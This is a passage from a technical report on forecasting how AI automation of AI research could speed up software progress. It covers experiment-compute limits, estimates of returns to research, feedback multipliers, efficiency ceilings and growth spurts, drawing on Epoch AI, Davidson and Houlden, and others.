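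The frontier-experiments version has a worse problem, because research compute is always a third of training compute in the data, so the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason. Once the regression controls for training compute, only headcount is left to explain. A σ near 0 then mostly means that headcount didn't follow relative wages, which is weak evidence about experiments.

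The value of σ affects whether software progress could keep accelerating on its own. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1 and the number of chips is fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if new ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. They consider that fairly implausible, because even a fixed human workforce would then produce explosive progress. If σ is above 1, they think acceleration is possible.

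### How laboratories divide their compute

Other evidence on spending suggests a ratio very different from one to three. Epoch AI estimated that only about 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to the final training runs of models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work. According to Epoch AI, experiments used most of OpenAI's total compute that year, even when the total includes the chips that served customers.

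Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research compute spending in January 2026 as they prepared to go public. Epoch AI compared this spending with the estimated cost of training the models they had published, and found that final training runs made up a minority of it at both companies. The pattern therefore holds for companies of very different sizes in two countries.

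These figures may differ from the ratio that Whitfill and Wu used partly because Epoch AI counts only final runs as training. An error in the ratio would not affect their estimates if it were the same every year. It matters only if companies changed how they divided their chips between 2014 and 2024, and nobody has published data showing whether they did.

The share left after final training runs also overstates experiment compute, because it includes compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training material and doesn't test ideas. None of these figures shows how many chips run AI researchers, the number most needed to forecast partial automation. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's total spending in 2025 at about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models, but the training figure doesn't separate experiments from final runs. Cunningham and colleagues list the division of research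 budgets between people, data, experiments and running AI among the biggest unknowns that companies could help resolve by publishing data.

Davidson's caps apply to the whole world's compute, so they should be compared with the AI companies' share of that total. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025. If the three gave a tenth of their chips to AI researchers, those researchers would have 2–3% of the world's total, far below his cap of 20%. The companies could reach the cap today only by diverting most of their chips from training, experiments and customers, though their share may grow. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

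### Do experiments limit the software loop?

Experiments may limit AI progress because it is hard to judge a research idea without testing it. If AI multiplies research labour a thousandfold while the number of chips stays the same, researchers mostly add to a queue of untested ideas. Better algorithms don't necessarily shorten the queue because, as Whitfill and Wu point out, an algorithmic advance makes experiments and the final training run more efficient by the same proportion, so a company can run no more near-frontier experiments than before.

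Companies still need to run experiments even when they can copy other companies' ideas. Epoch AI notes that companies such as MiniMax, which can learn from the leaders' published work, spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

But high spending on experiments doesn't show that labour can't replace them. In the Cobb-Douglas example, the company spends 60% of its research chips on experiments, yet more labour always produces more research. Spending shares show how valuable experiments are at current prices. To learn how well labour can replace experiments, a forecaster has to see what happens when prices or quantities change, which is why Whitfill and Wu needed a decade of data.

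One reply is that researchers can run smaller experiments. If a test a thousandth the size of a frontier model accurately predicts the frontier result, the company can run a thousand times as many useful tests. Whitfill and Wu show that if this ratio stays constant, research is faster, but whether progress can keep accelerating doesn't change. Small tests would change that only if AI kept getting better at learning from them, which seems plausible, but Whitfill and Wu have no data on it.

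Another reply is that better researchers choose better experiments. Research taste is a multiplier in the AI Futures Model, so doubling it doubles research effort even when chips are scarce. The AI Futures Project expects taste to be the main driver of any acceleration in software once AI can do all the research. In its median case, however, each doubling of research speed from taste alone takes 20% longer than the one before. The doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations. The effect is smaller before full automation, because AI adds little taste then.

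Researchers can also waste less compute by using AI to find bugs before a run starts, stop failing runs early and reuse old results. This reduces the compute needed for experiments but not for the final training run, so a company can run more experiments for each frontier model. Other savings lack this advantage because they apply to experiments and final runs alike. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that searches for better algorithms, reduced the time needed to train language models by 1%.

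Finally, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project expects companies with vast amounts of AI labour to move towards research that needs less experiment compute. His model leaves this out, which is one reason he personally expects AI to improve faster after the Automated Coder than the model predicts.

The dispute matters more as automation advances. Suppose experiment compute is fixed, the weights remain 0.4 and 0.6, and there is no parallelisation penalty. If AI doubles research labour, research input rises by a factor of 1.25 with a rho of −1, 1.32 with a rho of 0, and 1.37 with Whitfill and Wu's σ of 2.58. If labour rises tenfold, the factors are 1.6, 2.5 and 3.7. Forecasters who disagree about how easily labour can substitute for experiment compute should therefore expect similar speed-ups from the first half of automation, but very different ones as automation nears completion.

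The exception is a σ of 0, at which extra labour adds nothing at any stage and partial automation can't speed up software without more chips. The developers of the AI Futures Model think the limit is much weaker than that, but they aren't sure how strong it is. Their 90% range for the research speedup from unlimited coding labour, with no extra experiment compute, is 2 to 201 times. A better estimate probably has to come from experiments inside AI companies that give some teams more compute or more labour than others. Whitfill and Wu hope to run randomised trials for this purpose.

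## Returns to software research

More research effort improves algorithms, but each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. The returns to research, r, measure the net effect as the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. At r = 0.5, ten doublings of research input produce five doublings of efficiency, a 32-fold gain. At r = 1.5, they produce fifteen, a gain of about 33,000-fold. Published estimates of r for software span this range and extend beyond it.

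### The law of motion

The models take their rule for research from Jones's 1995 work on growth:

yearly change in S = a × R^lambda × S^(1−beta)

S is software efficiency, and R is research input, the combined contribution of people, AI and experiments. Lambda is the parallelisation penalty, and a is a constant that converts research into units of efficiency. Beta describes how much harder research becomes as algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate of efficiency, g:

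g = a × R^lambda × S^(−beta)

If beta is 0.5, the growth rate that the same researchers can produce falls by 29% when S doubles. If beta is 0, research never gets harder. If beta is negative, each discovery makes the next one easier, so even a fixed workforce would produce accelerating progress.

Growth stays steady only if R grows fast enough to offset the rising difficulty, which requires lambda × (growth of R) = beta × g. Rearranging this gives

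r = lambda/beta = (growth of S)/(growth of R)

A forecaster can therefore estimate r from two growth rates without knowing lambda or beta. If research input and efficiency both triple every year, r is 1. Defining r in terms of cumulative input gives the same number, because cumulative input grows at the same rate as yearly input once yearly input grows steadily.

Historical data constrain the ratio r = lambda/beta much more tightly than they constrain lambda and beta separately. *GATE* therefore sets lambda to 0.4, takes an r of 1.25 from earlier research and calculates beta as 0.4/1.25 = 0.32. It allows for about a factor of ten of uncertainty in beta.

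Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input gives r only if both rates are steady. If companies have just started hiring much faster, efficiency growth is still catching up, so the ratio is below the true r. If efficiency growth is slowing down, the ratio is above it.

### How the feedback multiplies growth

When AI does research, part of R depends on S. A better algorithm lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or train more capable ones. Suppose people supply H units of research labour, K is the compute that runs AI researchers, and AI labour equals S × K. In the Cobb-Douglas version of the task model,

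R = H^(1−f) × (S × K)^f

If H and K both grow at a rate n, R grows at n + f × g, because AI labour gains an extra g from better software. Steady growth requires g to equal r times the growth of R:

g = r × (n + f × g), so g = r × n/(1 − f × r)

Without AI, efficiency would grow at r × n. Automating a fixed share f of research multiplies this long-run growth rate by 1/(1 − f × r).

The multiplier sums the effects of repeated feedback. A 1% improvement in software adds f% to research input, which eventually adds f × r% to software, which adds (f × r)²% on the next round, and so on. If r is 1, automating 20% of research makes long-run growth 1.25 times as fast, and automating 50% doubles it. If r is 1.25, automating 50% makes growth 2.7 times as fast. With the same r, automating 80% brings f × r to 1, and the formula has no solution. Growth then keeps rising for as long as staff and chips keep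 growing.

If f × r is above 1, the acceleration is self-sustaining. Below 1, the feedback only multiplies growth that comes from elsewhere. Since f can't exceed 100%, an r below 1 rules out self-sustaining acceleration through software alone, but the effect can still be large. With an r of 0.825, full automation of research would make long-run growth 5.7 times as fast.

The multiplier is too small in one respect, because compute has been growing faster than staff. Suppose that each year staff doubles and the compute for AI researchers grows 3.3-fold, and that r is 1. Automating half the research then makes software improve 2.7 times as fast, instead of the doubling the multiplier gives, because AI labour grows with the extra chips as well as with better software.

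In another respect the Cobb-Douglas multiplier is too large, because the formula has no weak links. Kwa's version of the task model allows no substitution between tasks, so the only feedback comes from AI taking over new tasks. In that model, a 1% increase in effective compute raises the minimum gain by v × f%, where v is the steepness of Kwa's curve, between about 0.24 and 0.67. Replacing f with v × f gives a multiplier of 1.1 to 1.5 at half automation and r = 1, compared with 2 in the Cobb-Douglas case.

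### The first year and the long run

The factor 1/(1 − f × r) gives the eventual increase in growth, so a forecaster should not multiply this year's progress by it. Suppose AI permanently automates half of all research, r is 1 and lambda is two-thirds. Growth will eventually double. If research input grows threefold a year, half of that increase happens in a year and a half. If input grows 25% a year, the rate Davidson expected in 2023, that takes about seven and a half years.

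Automation also gives progress a separate, immediate boost. If freeing people from half the tasks doubles research input, a lambda of two-thirds makes progress 1.6 times as fast. This boost fades as researchers use up the easier ideas, while the boost from the feedback grows.

In a forecast, f changes every year, so growth never settles at the long-run rate for any particular f. The models therefore simulate the law of motion step by step. The multiplier is useful mainly for comparing assumptions, since it shows how a modest disagreement about r leads to a large disagreement about growth as f rises.

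### The recursive reproduction number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches the same threshold by an analogy with epidemics. An infection spreads if each case causes more than one other. Burtsev defines a recursive reproduction number

R_AI = chi × a/sigma

Here a measures how much a gain in AI capability raises the productivity of later research, and is a different quantity from the constant in the law of motion. Chi is the fraction of that gain that remains after testing, human review and the other steps before a new system is in use. Sigma measures how much harder further progress becomes. Small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next if R_AI is above 1, and shrink if it is below 1.

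If capability is the logarithm of S, the law of motion above implies that sigma equals beta and the combined gain, chi × a, equals lambda × f. R_AI then equals lambda × f/beta, or f × r. Burtsev notes that Cunningham and colleagues independently derived a closely related condition. Their condition multiplies r by how strongly research responds to AI capabilities and by how strongly capabilities respond to better algorithms.

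Burtsev's version adds the delay between an improvement and its return in a successor system. If R_AI is 1.5 and this delay is six months, extra staff or chips can't raise the growth rate of the amplification above about 0.8 a year (the natural logarithm of 1.5 divided by half a year). Faster growth requires shorter development cycles or a higher R_AI.

Fast progress is also poor evidence that R_AI is above 1. Spending more on people and chips speeds up research without changing the threshold, and a system that has just crossed the threshold may accelerate too slowly for anyone to notice. Burtsev shows that an industry can cross it before any company does. Suppose two equal companies each have an R_AI of 0.6 from their own improvements and gain another 0.5 from each other's. Neither could sustain acceleration alone, but the two together have an R_AI of 1.1.

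### Estimates of r

The broadest set of estimates since Davidson's 1.25 comes from Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, who studied five kinds of software. They found their best data in computer chess, where they estimated an r of 0.825 for the engine Stockfish. For the other four they reported these 90% intervals:

| Software | r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.42 |
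| Reinforcement learning (how little experience an AI needs to learn a task) | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs that test whether a logical formula can be true) | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed limits) | 0.25 to 3.10 |

Only the SAT interval lies entirely above 1. The vision interval is the one closest to modern AI training. At half automation, its low end gives a long-run multiplier of 1.7, and its high end gives no steady rate.

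Even the chess result is uncertain. The link between research effort and progress was statistically significant (p = 0.004), but Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho call it weak evidence because they could not correct for reverse causation, such as rapid progress attracting contributors. They also found that simply dividing the growth rates probably overestimates the chess returns by a lot.

*GATE* cites the same paper for its value of 1.25 and describes that value as typical of several kinds of software, including chess. The paper's own figure for chess is 0.825. If AI does half of the research, using 0.825 instead of 1.25 cuts the long-run multiplier from 2.7 to 1.7.

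Eth and Davidson (2025), in a report for Forethought, focused on estimating r and argued that it could be high enough for progress to accelerate once AI does all AI research. Davidson and Houlden (2025) extended that work in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Both reports draw heavily on Epoch AI's 2024 estimates, so their agreement with *GATE* that r may exceed 1 is not independent confirmation.

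Davidson and Houlden start from computer vision and apply five corrections.

| Correction | Reason | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| × 2 | Efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| × 1.45 | Gains after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better prompts | 4 |
| × 0.75 | Experiment compute no longer grows | 3 |
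| × 9/16 | Researchers no longer get new, larger hardware to find algorithms for | 1.7 |
| − 0.5 | Research gets harder faster as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

Their final range is 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60% chance that progress initially accelerates after full automation.

The largest correction, the factor of 2, comes from their definition of a software doubling as an improvement worth as much as running twice as many copies of the AI. Training that is twice as efficient lets a company train a more capable AI and run it more cheaply. They converted the extra capability into extra copies using small machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest about 2.5.

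Based on the experiments alone, the final r would be about 1.0, and without any such correction it would be 0.6. Whether the median is above or below the threshold therefore depends on an assumption about how many ordinary researchers one better researcher is worth.

Their r also differs from the one in the law of motion, which is lambda/beta. Theirs is lambda × alpha/beta, where alpha is the weight of thinking, as opposed to experiments, in research. A forecaster should set f to the AI share of thinking alone when using their r, and to the AI share of all research input, including experiments, when using lambda/beta. If thinking and experiments each have a weight of 0.5, AI that does 80% of the thinking supplies 40% of the research input. Using that 40% with their r would discount for experiments twice.

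When r is slightly above 1, software progress accelerates only mildly. With the median values for lambda (0.6) and alpha (0.5), each doubling of software takes about 3% less time than the one before if r is 1.2, and 37% more time if r is 0.4.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Cunningham and colleagues made a simpler estimate in 2026. They took efficiency to be tripling each year and assumed that research input was tripling too, since headcounts at leading companies had been growing two- to threefold a year and chips about 3.3-fold. These equal growth rates give an r of 1.

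Cunningham and colleagues also list other estimates of the yearly efficiency gain. The tripling comes from Ho and colleagues (2024) and covers pretraining, the main stage of training, in which a language model learns from an enormous body of text. Whitfill and colleagues (2025) estimated a 3.5-fold gain a year for the whole process of building a model, including the stages after pretraining, and Ho (2026) estimated a 10-fold gain for the same process. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that pretraining algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year at the size of frontier models, but only 1.5-fold at small sizes.

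The next table shows what each estimate implies if research input triples each year. Here r is the logarithm of the yearly efficiency gain divided by the logarithm of 3.

| Efficiency gain per year | r | Long-run multiplier at f = 20% | Long-run multiplier at f = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (small models) | 0.37 | 1.08 | 1.2 |
| 2.5 times (frontier models) | 0.83 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 3 times (pretraining) | 1 | 1.25 | 2 |
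| 3.5 times (whole process) | 1.14 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 10 times (whole process) | 2.1 | 1.7 | no steady rate |

At 20% automation, the lowest and highest estimates differ by a factor of 1.6. At 50% automation, the tenfold estimate already implies runaway growth, while the lowest implies a gain of about 20%.

The tenfold figure needs the most caution because it is the most recent estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues describe compute estimates for models since 2024 as uncertain. Research input may also have grown more than threefold. They cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If efficiency rose tenfold while research input rose fivefold, r would be 1.4 instead of 2.1. They kept the threefold figure because this use of compute probably still accounts for little of the total spending, so even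 very fast growth in it barely changes the average.

A direct measurement supports the lower figures. The training time needed to match GPT-2's pretraining performance fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Because GPT-2 is small by current standards, this rate is between the estimates for small and frontier models only under a loose definition of those sizes. The measurement also excludes gains from post-training.

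### Who gets the credit for past progress

Past progress came partly from researchers having more chips for experiments every year. Dividing efficiency growth by headcount growth therefore counts the chips' contribution as the researchers' own.

Suppose staff doubles each year, compute grows 3.3-fold and efficiency triples. Counting only staff as input gives an r of 1.6. To measure the growth of total input, Cunningham and colleagues weight each input's growth by its share of spending. If a third of spending goes to staff and two-thirds to compute, total input grows about 2.8-fold a year and r falls to about 1.1.

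The return r of 1.1 is for people and compute together. If AI replaces people's work but cannot create more chips, the share of research input it supplies, f, is only a third even at full automation. Then f × r is about 0.36, and long-run growth rises to 1.6 times its previous rate. Setting r to 1.6 and f to 100% would instead predict self-sustaining acceleration.

Ho and Whitfill make this argument in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). According to an automatically generated summary of the article, they used a weight of about two-thirds for compute, which cuts the effective returns roughly threefold, to below 1. The summary's exact figures may be wrong, but the threefold cut follows directly from the weight.

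Davidson and Houlden make a much smaller correction, from 4 to 3. They argue that near-frontier experiments matter most and that companies can't run more of them than before. If so, past progress came mostly from researchers' work, with little contribution from extra compute. Dividing their 4 by 3, instead of lowering it to 3, and keeping their other corrections would give a final r of about 0.5.

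This argument is hard to reconcile with the view that near-frontier experiments limit research absolutely. If the number of those experiments stayed flat and research could not advance without more of them, efficiency growth should have slowed as ideas got harder to find. It has been fairly steady, so either researchers can make progress without more near-frontier experiments, or smaller experiments matter more than the argument assumes.

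Data raise a similar problem. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's claim that most algorithmic progress comes from better data, such as better filtering of training text, and they regard filtering as a one-time gain. If companies bought much of their efficiency growth by paying for better data, a thousand more researchers might add less than past growth would lead us to expect. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to separate the contribution of data.

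### Headcount and research effort

Most estimates of research effort count all employees, but a growing AI company hires salespeople, lawyers and support staff as well as researchers. If total staff triples while the number of researchers only doubles, a true r of 1.6 would be measured as 1.0. The measured r is also too low if a company hires its strongest researchers first, because effective research effort then grows more slowly than the number of researchers.

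Companies also learn from one another's papers and from academic work. A company that doubles its staff in a year may owe much of that year's progress to a research community that grew more slowly. The company's efficiency growth divided by its headcount growth is then a poor measure of what its staff achieved.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring the growth in total research spending and subtracting the growth in the price of research inputs. This accounts for researcher quality, because better researchers are paid more, but no ready-made price index exists, because compute prices fall quickly while wages do not. They ask AI companies to publish staff numbers by role and seniority, which would let outsiders measure researchers and engineers separately.

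Because r is measured for people, using it to forecast AI's contribution relies on the law of motion's assumption that a unit of AI research work is equivalent to a unit of human work. METR tested this assumption in July 2026 by having AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small open-source language model. Contributors to the project estimated that each 1% speed-up costs about $2,500 of human labour. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, then nearly stopped improving after spending a few thousand dollars. This was a single agent run on one task, but it suggests that AI may exhaust the ideas it can find well before people do. If so, the r measured for people overstates what additional AI labour would achieve.

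### Algorithms that work only at large scale

Most estimates of algorithmic progress take the increase in AI capabilities, subtract the part explained by growth in training compute, and attribute the rest to better algorithms. This method assumes that capability C equals A × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute.

Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme alternative, in which capability is T multiplied by whichever of A and T is smaller. An algorithm then helps only if the company has enough compute to use it. Suppose A and T both start at 10, so capability is 100. If A rises to 1,000 and compute stays the same, the usual formula gives a capability of 10,000, but the alternative still gives 100.

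In the alternative world, the usual method would also give a wrong account of past progress. If A and T grew together, C would grow as T², and dividing C by T would leave a large remainder that looks like algorithmic progress. A forecaster would wrongly conclude that researchers could repeat the gain without more chips.

This matters for partial automation even though companies keep buying chips. Automation speeds up algorithmic progress more than the supply of chips, so A grows faster than T. In the extreme case, all the extra algorithmic progress is useless until compute catches up, and the software loop saves no time.

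Gundlach and colleagues found a much smaller gap, with gains of 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. The gap may exist because researchers expected compute to keep growing and so developed algorithms for large training runs. If chips became the scarce input, researchers would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do.

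Davidson and Houlden try to correct for scale by using OpenAI's finding that the compute needed to reach one fixed level of performance at classifying images halved every 16 months. Epoch AI's broader estimate for computer vision was a halving every 9 months. Multiplying r by the ratio of the two, 9/16, lowers it from 3 to 1.7. They note that this correction may be too large, because reaching a fixed performance level takes less hardware each year, and progress on a constant amount of hardware might be somewhat faster.

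## Ceilings on software efficiency

The law of motion for software puts no upper limit on efficiency, so running it for long enough gives absurd forecasts. With the median values of Davidson and Houlden, software efficiency doubles in about 11 days just after AI takes over all AI research. Each later doubling takes about 3% less time, so infinitely many doublings fit into 11 months. Lower returns to research prevent this but still let efficiency grow forever. If it tripled every year, it would be 200 trillion times higher after 30 years.

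Software efficiency must have some limit, because no algorithm will make a pocket calculator reason like a top human expert. *GATE* adds that many standard algorithms already run as fast as theory allows. For example, sorting a list by comparing items takes a provable minimum number of comparisons, and common methods come close to it. Nobody has proved such a minimum for training a capable AI, so forecasters estimate the ceiling indirectly.

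### Estimates of the ceiling

Estimates of the ceiling on software efficiency usually start from the human brain. If the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second, a person uses about 10^24 FLOP in 30 years of learning. That is 12 orders of magnitude less than Davidson's figure of 10^36 FLOP for training fully capable AI with 2020 algorithms. If software efficiency has tripled every year since 2020, about 10 of those 12 orders of magnitude remained at the start of 2025.

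Davidson and Houlden make the same comparison from a later starting point. They assume that AI able to do all AI research will take about 10^28 FLOP to train, which is 4 factors of ten more than human learning. Allowing for uncertainty, they use 2 to 6. They then argue that people learn far less efficiently than is possible, and they estimate the gains from seven improvements:

| Improvement on human learning | Gain |
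|---|---|
| Much more training data for a brain of a given size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Training only on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Algorithms without the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Extending the differences that make some people more able | 3 to 10 times |
| Better learning rules than evolution found | 3 to 30 times |
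| Better communication between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Together, these gains multiply to between 4 and 14 factors of ten. Davidson and Houlden cut the upper figure to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the 2 to 6 factors of ten between AI and human learning puts the ceiling 6 to 16 factors of ten above the software that first automates AI research.

The largest gain in the table rests on a finding that language models learn most efficiently from roughly 20 words or word fragments per parameter. The brain has about 10^14 synapses but, at one piece of data a second, takes in perhaps 10^9 pieces in 30 years. If brains followed the same rule, a well-trained system could match a brain with about 4.5 orders of magnitude less computation. Davidson and Houlden accept that brains may follow a different rule. The other six gains multiply to between 3 and 9 orders of magnitude.

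Overlap between the gains would also lower the bottom of the range, which they left at 4. The total is far larger than any gain on record. The 700-fold fall in the training time needed to match GPT-2 took seven years and is less than 3 factors of ten.

Their ceiling limits how capable an AI can become with a fixed amount of training compute. They expect a much closer limit on how far the compute needed for a given capability can fall, since nobody could train a fully capable AI with the compute that GPT-4 uses to generate one token. The first limit is the one that matters for forecasting dates, because companies will use all the training compute they can afford.

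*GATE* sets a much lower ceiling. The paper lists a default of 10,000 times the efficiency of software at the start of 2025, but its written justification gives 100,000 times. Users can choose any value from 50 times to 100 million times. Epoch AI calls the value highly speculative and offers three arguments for it.

One estimate of the ceiling comes from the brain comparison, which gives 12 factors of ten. Another uses a theorem by Bubeck and Sellke about how many parameters a smooth function needs to fit a set of examples. Epoch AI applied it to ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and estimated that a leading image classifier could have been trained with about 10 factors of ten less computation. But the theorem depends on the number of training examples, and the calculation uses the number of categories, 1,000, instead. With the roughly 1.28 million photographs in the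 usual training set, the same formula gives a saving of only 4 to 5 factors of ten.

The remaining argument extrapolates from past progress. Algorithms improved by about 4 factors of ten in the decade after 2014, and Epoch AI thinks another 4 are more likely than not. This estimate is the closest to the default, but it is a reason to expect at least 4 more factors of ten and doesn't show that progress would stop there.

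The next table puts the estimates on one scale. For Davidson and Houlden, it uses a version of their model that starts from 2025 AI and adds 3 factors of ten for the progress still to come before AI can do all AI research.

| Estimate | Factors of ten above 2025 software |
|---|---|
| *GATE*, default | 4 or 5 |
| *GATE*, full range | 1.7 to 8 |
| Human learning, with Davidson's training requirement | about 10 |
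| Davidson and Houlden | 9 to 19, midpoint 14 |

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* gives a total of 9 to 15 factors of ten, but it takes the gains beyond human learning from Davidson and Houlden, so it adds little independent support. If software efficiency has kept tripling, companies had used up about 0.8 factors of ten by October 2026. That is a small part of most of these estimates, but about half of the lowest one.

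### How a ceiling enters the equations

The simplest way to model a ceiling is a hard stop, in which the law of motion runs unchanged until efficiency reaches its maximum and software progress then ends. If efficiency triples each year, it gains 0.48 factors of ten annually, so a ceiling 4 factors of ten away takes about 8 years to reach, one 8 away takes 17 years, and one 12 away takes 25. If AI doubles the pace, to ninefold a year, these times fall to about 4, 8 and 13 years.

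A hard stop is probably unrealistic, since researchers would find the last improvements harder to make than the early ones. *GATE* therefore multiplies the growth rate of software efficiency by the fraction of the distance that remains:

(log S_max − log S) / (log S_max − log S_0)

S_max is the ceiling on software efficiency, S_0 is efficiency at the start, and S is efficiency now. When efficiency is halfway from S_0 to S_max on a log scale, software improves half as fast as it would without a ceiling. Efficiency keeps getting closer to the ceiling but never reaches it.

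Suppose research effort grows fast enough that software efficiency would triple each year if there were no ceiling. The table shows how long the next 3 factors of ten would take.

| Distance to the ceiling | Hard stop | Gradual slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 4 factors of ten | 6.3 years | 11.6 years |
| 8 factors of ten | 6.3 years | 7.9 years |
| 12 factors of ten | 6.3 years | 7.2 years |

The two methods differ by less than a year if the ceiling is 12 orders of magnitude away, but by more than five years if it is 4 away. A forecaster who assumes a nearby ceiling therefore needs to consider the slowdown carefully.

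Davidson and Houlden also use a gradual slowdown, but apply it to r, the returns to research. Each doubling of software lowers r by the same amount, until r reaches 0 at the ceiling. If people do all the research and research input grows steadily, their rule has the same long-run effect as the *GATE* rule, because halving r halves software growth.

If AI does part of the research, the slowdown is stronger, because a lower r also weakens the feedback. If AI does half the research, the long-run growth formula from the law of motion implies that software growth drops by two-thirds when r falls from 1 to 0.5.

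In their median case, r starts at 1.2 after full automation, and the ceiling is 44 doublings away. Progress speeds up by about 16% over the first eight doublings, then slows as r falls below 1. Software improves at a little over half its initial speed halfway to the ceiling, and at about a thirtieth of its initial speed three-quarters of the way there.

Davidson and Houlden lowered their estimate of r from 1.7 to 1.2 because r starts to decline before full automation. With a ceiling about 10 factors of ten away, r falls by 0.17 with each factor of ten, and they expected software to improve by about 3 factors of ten by 2030. If they had put the ceiling 5 factors of ten away, r would have fallen to about 0.7 by then, too low for software progress to keep accelerating on its own.

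Davidson and Houlden say their rule could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might stay near today's level until software is within a factor of ten of the limit, in which case a hard stop would be the better approximation. Returns might also collapse much earlier, if many of the remaining improvements need enormous experiments that no company can afford.

### When a ceiling changes the date of full automation

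If software efficiency gains stop abruptly at a ceiling, the ceiling affects the date of full automation only if it is lower than the gains that software must contribute. A company can get the rest of the effective compute it needs from more and better chips.

Suppose full automation needs 8 more factors of ten of effective compute, software efficiency triples each year, and physical compute grows 2.6-fold a year, the rate in Kwa's model. Full automation then arrives after 9 years, with software contributing 4.3 of the 8 factors of ten. If AI doubles the pace of software progress throughout, software contributes 5.6 factors of ten and full automation arrives after 5.8 years. The table shows how ceilings on software efficiency change these results.

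| Ceiling | Software at normal pace | Software at double pace | Years saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 factors of ten | 9.6 years | 9.6 years | 0 |
| 5 factors of ten | 9.0 years | 7.2 years | 1.7 |
| 6 or more | 9.0 years | 5.8 years | 3.1 |

With a ceiling of 4, software reaches its limit before full automation at either pace. The company must then wait for physical compute to supply the other 4 factors, which takes 9.6 years however quickly software improved. The software loop therefore saves no time, though AI that improved chips or raised spending still could.

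A ceiling can therefore cancel the timeline shift even if it barely changes the forecast made without AI's help. In the example, a ceiling of 4 delays that forecast by less than a year and the forecast with AI's help by almost four years. Software progresses further with AI's help, so it reaches a ceiling that it might never reach otherwise.

How likely this is depends on the starting point. Davidson puts 4 factors of ten between 20% and full automation, and software could supply all of them without reaching the ceiling suggested by human learning. Under the *GATE* default, progress made before AI reaches 20% would already have covered part of the distance to the ceiling, and software progress would slow well before full automation. In most forecasts with a ceiling of 10 or more, the ceiling matters mainly after full automation, when it determines how long software can keep improving rapidly.

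Scarce experiment compute limits the speed of research, which is a different kind of ceiling from a limit on software efficiency. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* expresses it as a maximum speed of progress, such as 100 times today's. Both limits can apply, and a forecaster needs to set them separately. At ten times today's pace, software gains 4.8 factors of ten a year, so it would reach an efficiency ceiling 12 factors of ten away in about two and a half years. Extra experiment compute raises only the speed limit.

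### Temporary acceleration

So far, this report has used one number to represent all the algorithms in an AI system. But training depends on many components, and some may reach their limits long before others. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some components than with others, which could cause short periods of acceleration that they call "growth spurts".

A spurt can end because the components that AI doesn't improve come to use most of the compute. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half of the compute. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the compute needed falls from 100 units to 55, and overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. Another tenfold improvement to that process lowers the compute needed only to 50.5 units. Even an unlimited improvement to that process could at most double overall efficiency.

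The feedback loop weakens just as sharply. At first, a 1% gain in the improved process raises overall efficiency by 0.5%. After the tenfold improvement, a 1% gain adds 0.09%, and after the hundredfold improvement, only 0.01%. A loop that could sustain itself at the beginning would lose nearly all its strength unless AI also learned to improve the other process.

Spurts can also end because the component being improved has a low ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel, a low-level routine that carries out the arithmetic on a chip. If a kernel already achieves 50% of the chip's possible speed, its efficiency can only double, however many AI engineers work on it. Doubling is 0.3 factors of ten, or about seven and a half months of software progress at threefold a year. Researchers have improved other algorithms by several factors of ten, and those may still have far more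 room to improve.

AI may well start with the parts of AI software that have the least room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to help most where ideas take few resources to test, as in making a trained model run faster. They expect it to help less with new architectures, the basic designs of AI systems, because testing one takes many resources. If the easily tested improvements also have low ceilings, early automation would produce a burst of gains followed by a slowdown. METR's agents stalled early on NanoGPT, which fits this pattern, though they may have run out of good ideas.

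A spurt still brings full automation forward, but by a limited amount. Suppose AI quickly finds improvements that make software ten times as efficient in total, and software progress then returns to its old pace. Effective compute is then ten times what it would otherwise have been. If software efficiency triples and physical compute grows 2.6-fold each year, this brings full automation forward by at most 1.1 years. A forecaster who extrapolated from progress during the spurt could predict a much larger effect.

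## AI in chip design and the price of computation

A company that has run out of software improvements can still raise its effective compute by buying more physical computation, and better chips let each dollar buy more of it. Epoch AI's *GATE* takes Nvidia's widely used H100 chip as its starting point. An H100 does about 10^15 FLOP a second and costs $30,000 to $40,000, or roughly 10^18 FLOP a year for each dollar of purchase price.

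### How research lowers the price

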